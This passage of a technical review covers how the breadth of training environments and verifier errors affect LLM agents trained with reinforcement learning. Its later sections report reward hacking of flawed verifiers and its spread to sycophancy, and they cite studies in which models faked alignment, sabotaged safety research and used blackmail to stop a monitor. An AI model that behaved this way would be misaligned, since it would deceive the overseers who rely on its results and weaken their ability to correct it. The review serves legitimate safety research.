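An environment can also be new in that nothing like it appeared in pre-training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, measured this with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a perplexity of 164 on the symbols of a Sokoban board, compared with 7 for random guessing among the seven possible symbols. Its perplexity on ALFWorld's ordinary English descriptions was 6.

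They trained small models directly on Sokoban, FrozenLake (crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole) and Sudoku. In Sokoban, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average success rate rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. The same pattern appeared in FrozenLake, though in Sokoban pass@8 rose for two of the four models.

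These results come from the training environment, so they don't measure transfer to a held-out one. They show that training in an unfamiliar environment can raise the average while increasing the number of tasks the model never solves, which gives GRPO fewer tasks to learn from.

Giving the model the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets alongside the grid lowered the perplexity to about 20 and raised average success after training to 52.7%. Chen and colleagues then added a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to describe the current state and predict the next one. Average success reached 59.8% and pass@8 reached 69.5%. Liu and colleagues had also needed coordinates in Sokoban, because reinforcement learning with the original grid hardly improved their model.

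The skill the model learned in Sokoban showed no sign of transferring to FrozenLake, another grid game with the same four moves. When Chen and colleagues tested both models there, the trained model's average success rate was 15.9% and the untrained model's was 17.2%, while pass@8 was 49.2% for both. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small drop means little.

### One sandbox for many subjects

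Another approach is to give the model one general-purpose environment and bring every task into it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, used a virtual computer with a command line, a file editor and a command for finishing. For training, they stored encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and other documents as files, often with unrelated files as distractors, and asked questions about them. They then tested two Qwen3 models on seven kinds of task:

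| Test | 4B model before | 4B model after | 30B model before | 30B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 53.3 | 41.5 | 42.7 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 56.7 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 17.6 | 23.9 | 36.1 |
| Instruction following | 29.0 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| Software repair | 11.2 | 12.8 | 45.0 | 48.0 |

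The smaller model improved on all seven tests. The larger model's scores fell slightly in biomedicine and by 2.3 points in instruction following, although Cheng and colleagues report gains in every domain for both models. Nearly three quarters of the larger model's total gain came from the long-document test, which was the most similar to the training tasks.

The smaller model seems to have learned mainly how to use the sandbox. Before training, it scored 46.0% in mathematics without the sandbox and 32.5% with it, because it took an average of 23.7 turns per task and rarely ran a useful command. After training, it averaged 7.0 turns and did slightly better with the sandbox than without.

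Training on mathematics alone gave most of the benefit of training on a broader set of document tasks, but training on software repair alone gave very little. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model in the same sandbox, its average over the seven tests rose from 23.9% to 31.4% with mathematics, 25.0% with software repair, and 32.7% with the general document tasks.

In six of the seven tests, the model worked in the sandbox it had trained in, so only the tasks were new. These results support giving an agent the same computer everywhere to reduce the number of new environments it encounters. They don't show how well it would perform with an unfamiliar booking system that it can reach only through the system's own tools.

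### The number of training environments

The right way to measure the effect of breadth is to add variety while keeping the amount of practice the same, as Procgen did. The closest language-model study is RLVE (Zeng et al., 2025), which used 400 generators of reasoning problems and reported that enlarging the collection consistently improved general reasoning. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 raised its mean score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.4 points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.5 points, with more than three times the compute. However, RLVE's environments pose single-answer problems and involve no tools or customers.

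For agents, recent large collections show that training in generated environments works, but not how many environments it takes. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, built 4,567 environments for command-line work from sources such as questions on Stack Overflow. Each has its own files, software and tests, but the agent always uses the same command line. To save compute, they left out environments that were too hard for the starting model and trained on a random 560 of the rest. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

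| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, one attempt | 3.1 | 10.7 |
| Translating C programs to Rust, best of four | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| Compiling software projects, best of four | 6.7 | 40.0 |
| Repairing small programs, best of four | 7.5 | 15.0 |

Other people built all four tests, so the gains show some transfer beyond the generator that made the training environments. The largest gain, from one solved task to six, is less certain than its size suggests because the compilation benchmark has only 15 tasks. The much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 40% to 43% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the margin of error is 2.5 points, so this gain could be chance.

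Shen and colleagues' main experiments all use one sample of 560 environments, so they don't show whether the gains from adding environments were flattening by that point. A run with the same number of rollouts in 56 environments might have done much worse or nearly as well.

*AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, uses more varied environments. The team generated 5,018 environments with about 255,000 tools, covering consumer services, business systems and office work. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 53,000 examples and then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. On the hard part of their own benchmark, success rose from 9.2% to 37.1%. The team removed duplicates of training tasks from the benchmark, but the benchmark and the training tasks share a list of domains and some generation methods. The result therefore mainly shows improvement on new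 tasks in familiar kinds of environment.

The model also improved on three benchmarks from other developers, by 11 to 20 points. This is consistent with DeepSeek-V3.2's finding that training in generated environments improves results on outside benchmarks. But the baseline is an untrained model, which lacks the supervised fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning and the exposure to thousands of environments. The team's main experiments don't isolate the effect of environment diversity, because they don't include a model trained on the same number of tasks from fewer environments.

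The best controlled evidence about breadth in agents concerns interfaces. Alibaba's team held the amount of data constant, and scores rose with the number of tool formats. For whole environments, the published agent results covered here don't establish whether training on a thousand works better than training on a hundred.

### Success on every attempt

Even an accurate average score in a new environment doesn't show how consistently the agent performs there. An airline that handles the same kind of refund every day needs an agent that gets it right each time. To measure this consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks, whereas pass@k requires only one success in k attempts.

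If an agent solves a task with probability p, the task contributes p^k to pass^k. To estimate this from n attempts with c successes, one counts the groups of k attempts in which all succeed:

pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, with eight successes in ten attempts, pass^4 is 70/210, or about 33%, although the average success rate is 80%. GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench's retail tasks was below 25%.

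Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%. An agent that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent looks about twice as reliable, but if the tasks it never solves make up one whole environment, its success rate there is zero, while the first agent's is 90%.

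Pass^k therefore measures consistency, not worst-case performance across environments. It can be high even when the model fails completely in one environment. To check for that, a developer would calculate the average and pass^k for each environment and report the lowest of each.

### The lowest scores in published results

Few of these studies report enough results to identify the lowest score in a new environment. Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues come closest, because they publish a score for every pair of training and test environments. In both studies, training often reduced the lowest score. The worst held-out score was 4.5%, from the smaller Qwen2.5 model in ALFWorld after training in BabyAI. It had scored 13.2% before that training. But each of these models trained in only one environment, so the results don't show whether training in a thousand environments would have prevented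 such drops.

The results for *AgentOmnia* are the most informative about a broad mixture. On τ²-bench, the average rose from 56.0% to 75.8%:

| τ²-bench domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Retail | 67.1 | 70.4 |
| Telecom | 33.3 | 89.5 |

Nearly 95% of the total gain came from the telecom domain, and the airline score did not noticeably improve. The lowest domain score still doubled, from 33.3% to 67.5%, because telecom had been the weakest domain. On VitaBench, the score for the weakest of the four kinds of task also rose, from 6.6% to 20.4%.

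On DeepPlanning, a test of long plans, the model's average score rose from 5.0% to 16.3%, entirely because its success rate on shopping tasks rose from 10.0% to 32.5%. In travel planning, it produced no fully correct plan before or after training, though its partial scores improved.

The model improved in 76 of the 90 domains in the team's own benchmark, stayed the same in 12 and got worse in two. This is good evidence of broad improvement, but the count doesn't show how well the model does in its weakest domains, because a rise from 0% to 10% counts as much as one from 50% to 90%.

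The benchmark also has too few tasks to measure whether a model reaches a minimum success rate in each domain. Its 644 hard tasks average about seven per domain. Even a model with a 37% chance of success on every task would fail all seven tasks in a given domain about 4% of the time, so on average it would score zero in three or four of the 90 domains by chance.

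## Reward errors shared by many environments

Training rewards and most test scores come from verifiers, which make mistakes. In a broad mixture of environments, mistakes that differ between environments largely cancel out. For example, a customer-service agent might start ending its reports with "I have double-checked everything", whether or not it has. If some verifiers score reports with this sentence slightly higher and others slightly lower, the sentence has almost no effect on the average reward across 1,800 environments. But if one language model scores the reports in all of them and gives higher scores to those with the sentence, the sentence raises the reward everywhere, and each new environment scored by that model reinforces the habit.

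Environments often share a source of error. A model that generates hundreds of shop environments may get refunds wrong in the same way each time. Verifiers that check only whether the right order exists all miss an extra order the agent placed by mistake. A scaffold that shortens long outputs hides the same part of them from every verifier. DeepSeek-V3.2's generated environments could have this problem, because the same agent wrote the tasks, the solutions and the verifiers.

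Even reward flaws that differ between environments don't always cancel out, because a policy that can tell the environments apart may learn a separate trick for each. Breadth helps here because with about 2.4 tasks per environment, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, the policy gets little practice at any single trick.

### The effective number of independent environments

Suppose each environment gives some habit a bonus, which can be positive or negative, and the bonuses in any two environments have the same correlation ρ. The average bonus over N environments then varies as much as it would over a smaller number of independent ones:

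effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to 1,800 environments in which the bonus has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The correlations are assumed, not measured.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number | Standard deviation of the average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 0.2 points |
| 0.01 | 95 | 1.0 points |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.2 points |

At a correlation of 0.05, doubling the number of environments to 3,600 raises the effective number only from 19.8 to 19.9, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. A developer would need environments with a different source of error to exceed that limit. Li and colleagues say that methods for evaluating the diversity of environments are under-researched, so developers have little guidance for estimating ρ.

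Researchers have measured such correlations for language models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors. These judges all scored the same items, so the figures don't give ρ for a training mixture, but they show that verifiers from several companies provide fewer independent checks than there are companies.

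### A coin that never moved

A feature shared by every training environment can lead an agent to learn the wrong goal even when every reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a Procgen game. The levels have varied obstacles and enemies, and the agent earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

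*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels that collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels where it had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The agent picked up many of these coins only because they were in its path. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the 100,000 levels were no more useful than one for telling the two goals apart.

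Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, and more randomisation reduced it further. The incentive to seek the coin was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still picks it up about 55% of the time, ignoring it in 2% of levels lowers the average reward by less than 1%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

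Langosco and colleagues had less success in mazes, where they varied the position of the cheese within a region around one corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed therefore differs between environments, but in both games the reward's position had to vary. Similarly, if every customer in training remembers her order correctly, "believe the customer" and "check the record" earn the same reward. Adding a thousand more shops with such customers won't favor one habit over the other, but adding a few customers who misremember might.

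### How often verifiers accept wrong work

*VeriCUA* (2026) tested automatically generated verifiers for agents that operate phones and computers. The verifiers accepted 16.9% of failed attempts in one test environment, 21.7% in another and 25.9% in a third. A method that inspects the application before writing the checks lowered the rate to 7.7% in the first environment and 13.9% in the third, though it gave no verdict on about a fifth of the attempts in the third. In *SCALECUA* (2026), generated judges agreed with human experts on 82.5% of 160 attempts.

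Environments built more carefully have lower error rates. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that its verifier accepted 2 of the 100 invalid results in a blinded audit of 200 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 7%. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), verification and repair reduced the share of generated web tasks wrongly marked as feasible from 12.4% to 2.3%.

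The measured rate also depends on how hard someone looks for errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used language models to search for patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference repair. Claude Sonnet 4 found them for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. Some of these differences are harmless, but in 21.8% of tasks the stronger model's patch differed on a case that the bug report describes. A policy under training may likewise find errors late in a run that it couldn't find at the start.

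Rajan also looked at rollouts that developers had used as training data because the rollouts passed the tests. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of 873 rollouts in one set to be wrong repairs, and 5.4% of 485 in another. No person checked these verdicts. The first figure rises to 10.5% if it also includes repairs that only a second model judged wrong.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

An error rate alone doesn't determine what a policy learns. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that it matters more whether the policy can trigger the error on purpose. If errors are random, the gap in expected reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to

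J = 1 − (rate of accepting wrong answers) − (rate of rejecting right ones)

A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones leaves a gap of 0.7, so the policy still learns in the right direction, usually more slowly. In one experiment, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score in mathematics only from 75.85 to 72.02. (Other models coped much worse.)

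Errors that depend on something the policy can control are more dangerous. In an arithmetic experiment covered by the review, the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. GRPO makes this worse on hard tasks, because the only rollout in a group to pass gets the largest possible advantage, even if the verifier passed it by mistake.

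Policies don't exploit every flaw, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed scores on held-out problems by only 0.20 points, and that the problem didn't grow over 800 steps. Many of the supposed errors were also not errors, and the share of disputed programs classed as wrong fell from 69% to 48% as the audit's rules became more precise. In contrast, *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study in which making half the training verifiers too permissive lowered true capability by 7 points.

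Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in agentic tasks, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The claim that shared errors survive in a mixture of a thousand agent environments therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on smaller experiments.

### Effects outside the flawed environments

The effective-number formula treats each habit separately, but a policy may learn a more general habit from several unrelated flaws, which is to look for whatever the verifier doesn't check. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Training a policy to exploit a coding reward raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its exploitation of the coding reward from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on three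 kinds of exploitation together had a larger effect than training on any one alone. The policy was trained specifically to exploit rewards, so ordinary training might have a weaker effect.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that reward exploitation learned on one task carried over to unseen domains. Distillation can pass it on too. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the paper, only 1.2% of the distillation examples contained exploitation, yet two of the six models trained on them began exploiting the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A developer who merges specialist models by distillation should therefore check each one for exploitation first.

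The most serious reported effects of reward errors are on behavior outside the rewarded tasks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) gave models information about how to exploit rewards, then trained them in real coding environments that were vulnerable to these methods. The models learned to exploit the rewards. In other settings, they also cooperated with malicious actors, pretended to share their developer's aims, and tried to sabotage safety research, although none of the rewards were meant to encourage this.

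Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chats, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks. More varied safety training was effective, which supports diversity in safety examples but not in coding environments. Another remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable, so that it didn't associate this with bad intentions.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and only 103 coding problems, whose tests they deliberately made incorrect. Misbehaviour in unrelated scenarios, such as blackmail to stop a monitoring system, rose as the model learned to exploit the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to exploit them. As before, telling the model that exploitation was acceptable prevented the spread, though Jose and Stastny cite another replication in which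 this made no measurable difference.

Both experiments gave the model hints about the flaws, so they don't show how often a model would find them unaided in a broad mixture of environments. But they show that the damage from a flawed group of environments may spread beyond that group, even when the rewards elsewhere are good. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents in 2026, but no public evidence links these incidents to the breadth of the agents' training.

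### Worst-case objectives computed from wrong rewards

Errors in the rewards can make a worst-case objective focus on the wrong group. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 50% of tasks in group A and 20% in group B, but B's verifier also accepts most of the failures, so B's measured success rate is 80%. Group DRO then treats A as the worst group and moves weight away from B.

Minimax regret can encourage a policy to exploit the verifier. Suppose the best honest policy succeeds on 70% of the tasks in an environment, while a policy that exploits the verifier scores 100%. The honest policy then has a measured regret of 30 points, even though no honest policy could do better. If this is the largest regret of any environment in the mixture, training will push the policy towards exploiting the verifier.

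### Sound verifiers in part of the mixture

Developers can try to break a pattern of errors shared by many environments by using verifiers with different weaknesses, auditing them, and including environments in which the shortcut fails. In CoinRun, it was enough for 2% of environments to be of this last kind, but in the other 98%, an agent earned the same reward for going for the coin as for going right. A shortcut that exploits a verifier's errors usually earns more than doing the task as intended, so a larger share may be needed.

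Suppose a shortcut always earns the reward in flawed environments and never in sound ones, while honest work succeeds a fraction h of the time in both. If s is the share of sound environments, honest work earns more on average only when

h > 1 − s

For honest work to earn more reward than exploiting the shared error, a policy that succeeds honestly 60% of the time needs more than 40% of its environments to be sound, and one that succeeds 10% of the time needs more than 90%. Sound verifiers therefore matter most on hard tasks. If the policy can tell which environments are sound, any share below 100% leaves an incentive to exploit the rest. Gupta and Joshi report results consistent with this. With a trusted verifier on every tenth training step, progress that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a complete collapse required one on every second step.

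Requiring a rollout to pass two verifiers also helps if their errors are sufficiently independent. If each verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, 4% pass both when the errors are independent, and about 10% pass both when the correlation is 0.39, the value Kohli measured among judges. Pairing a language model with a different type of check, such as running the program, might be more reliable. Rajan's results support this. Of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites, 61.9% rejected the correct solution. Running the tests on that solution exposes this mistake immediately.

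Audits before training don't catch every flaw. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large reinforcement-learning run whose developers had already audited the environments. They kept checking rollouts during training and found that some environments revealed the answers and others contained broken tasks. They made 305 more fixes in 114 environment repositories and also changed the shared sandbox and scaffold. The fixes to shared components matter most for the effective number of environments, because each can remove a flaw from many environments at once.

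### Deterministic environments

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026), a position paper from Alibaba, argues that the quality of environments limits agents more than developers recognise. It calls for environments that give stable answers, rank results faithfully, respond within a stated time and let an independent source check each result. If the environment responds correctly at each step with independent probability δ, a task of k steps succeeds at most δ^k of the time. At δ = 0.9, that is at most 53% for six steps and 35% for ten.

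Ding and Wang conclude that improving environments helps more than making models robust. Their formula for retries weakens this conclusion, because an agent that can recognise a wrong response and try each step twice raises its success rate over ten steps from 35% to 90%. They answer that time and cost limit the number of retries. Training only in stable environments would also remove the practice with unreliable tools that helped NoisyAgent and LongCat.

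Consistency doesn't protect against shared reward errors either. Ding and Wang point out that δ is zero for an environment that always returns the same wrong answer. In training, a consistent mistake can be worse than an erratic one. In the arithmetic experiment, the model learned to use the word that always fooled the verifier, but it didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Their more useful proposal for this problem is to take rewards from outcomes that someone outside the training system confirms, such as a cleared payment or a delivered parcel. They argue that commercial platforms can supply such outcomes at scale. This is plausible, but they present no training experiment, and Alibaba runs such platforms.

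Ding and Wang also bound the damage from verifier errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the measured and true average rewards differ by at most √(2ε), where ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes the verifier reports and the true ones. With ε at 0.02, a measured success rate of 80% guarantees a true rate of at least 60%. The guarantee weakens if the policy learns to exploit the verifier, because ε then grows. The bound doesn't depend on the number of environments, so adding more with the same kind of verifier doesn't tighten it.
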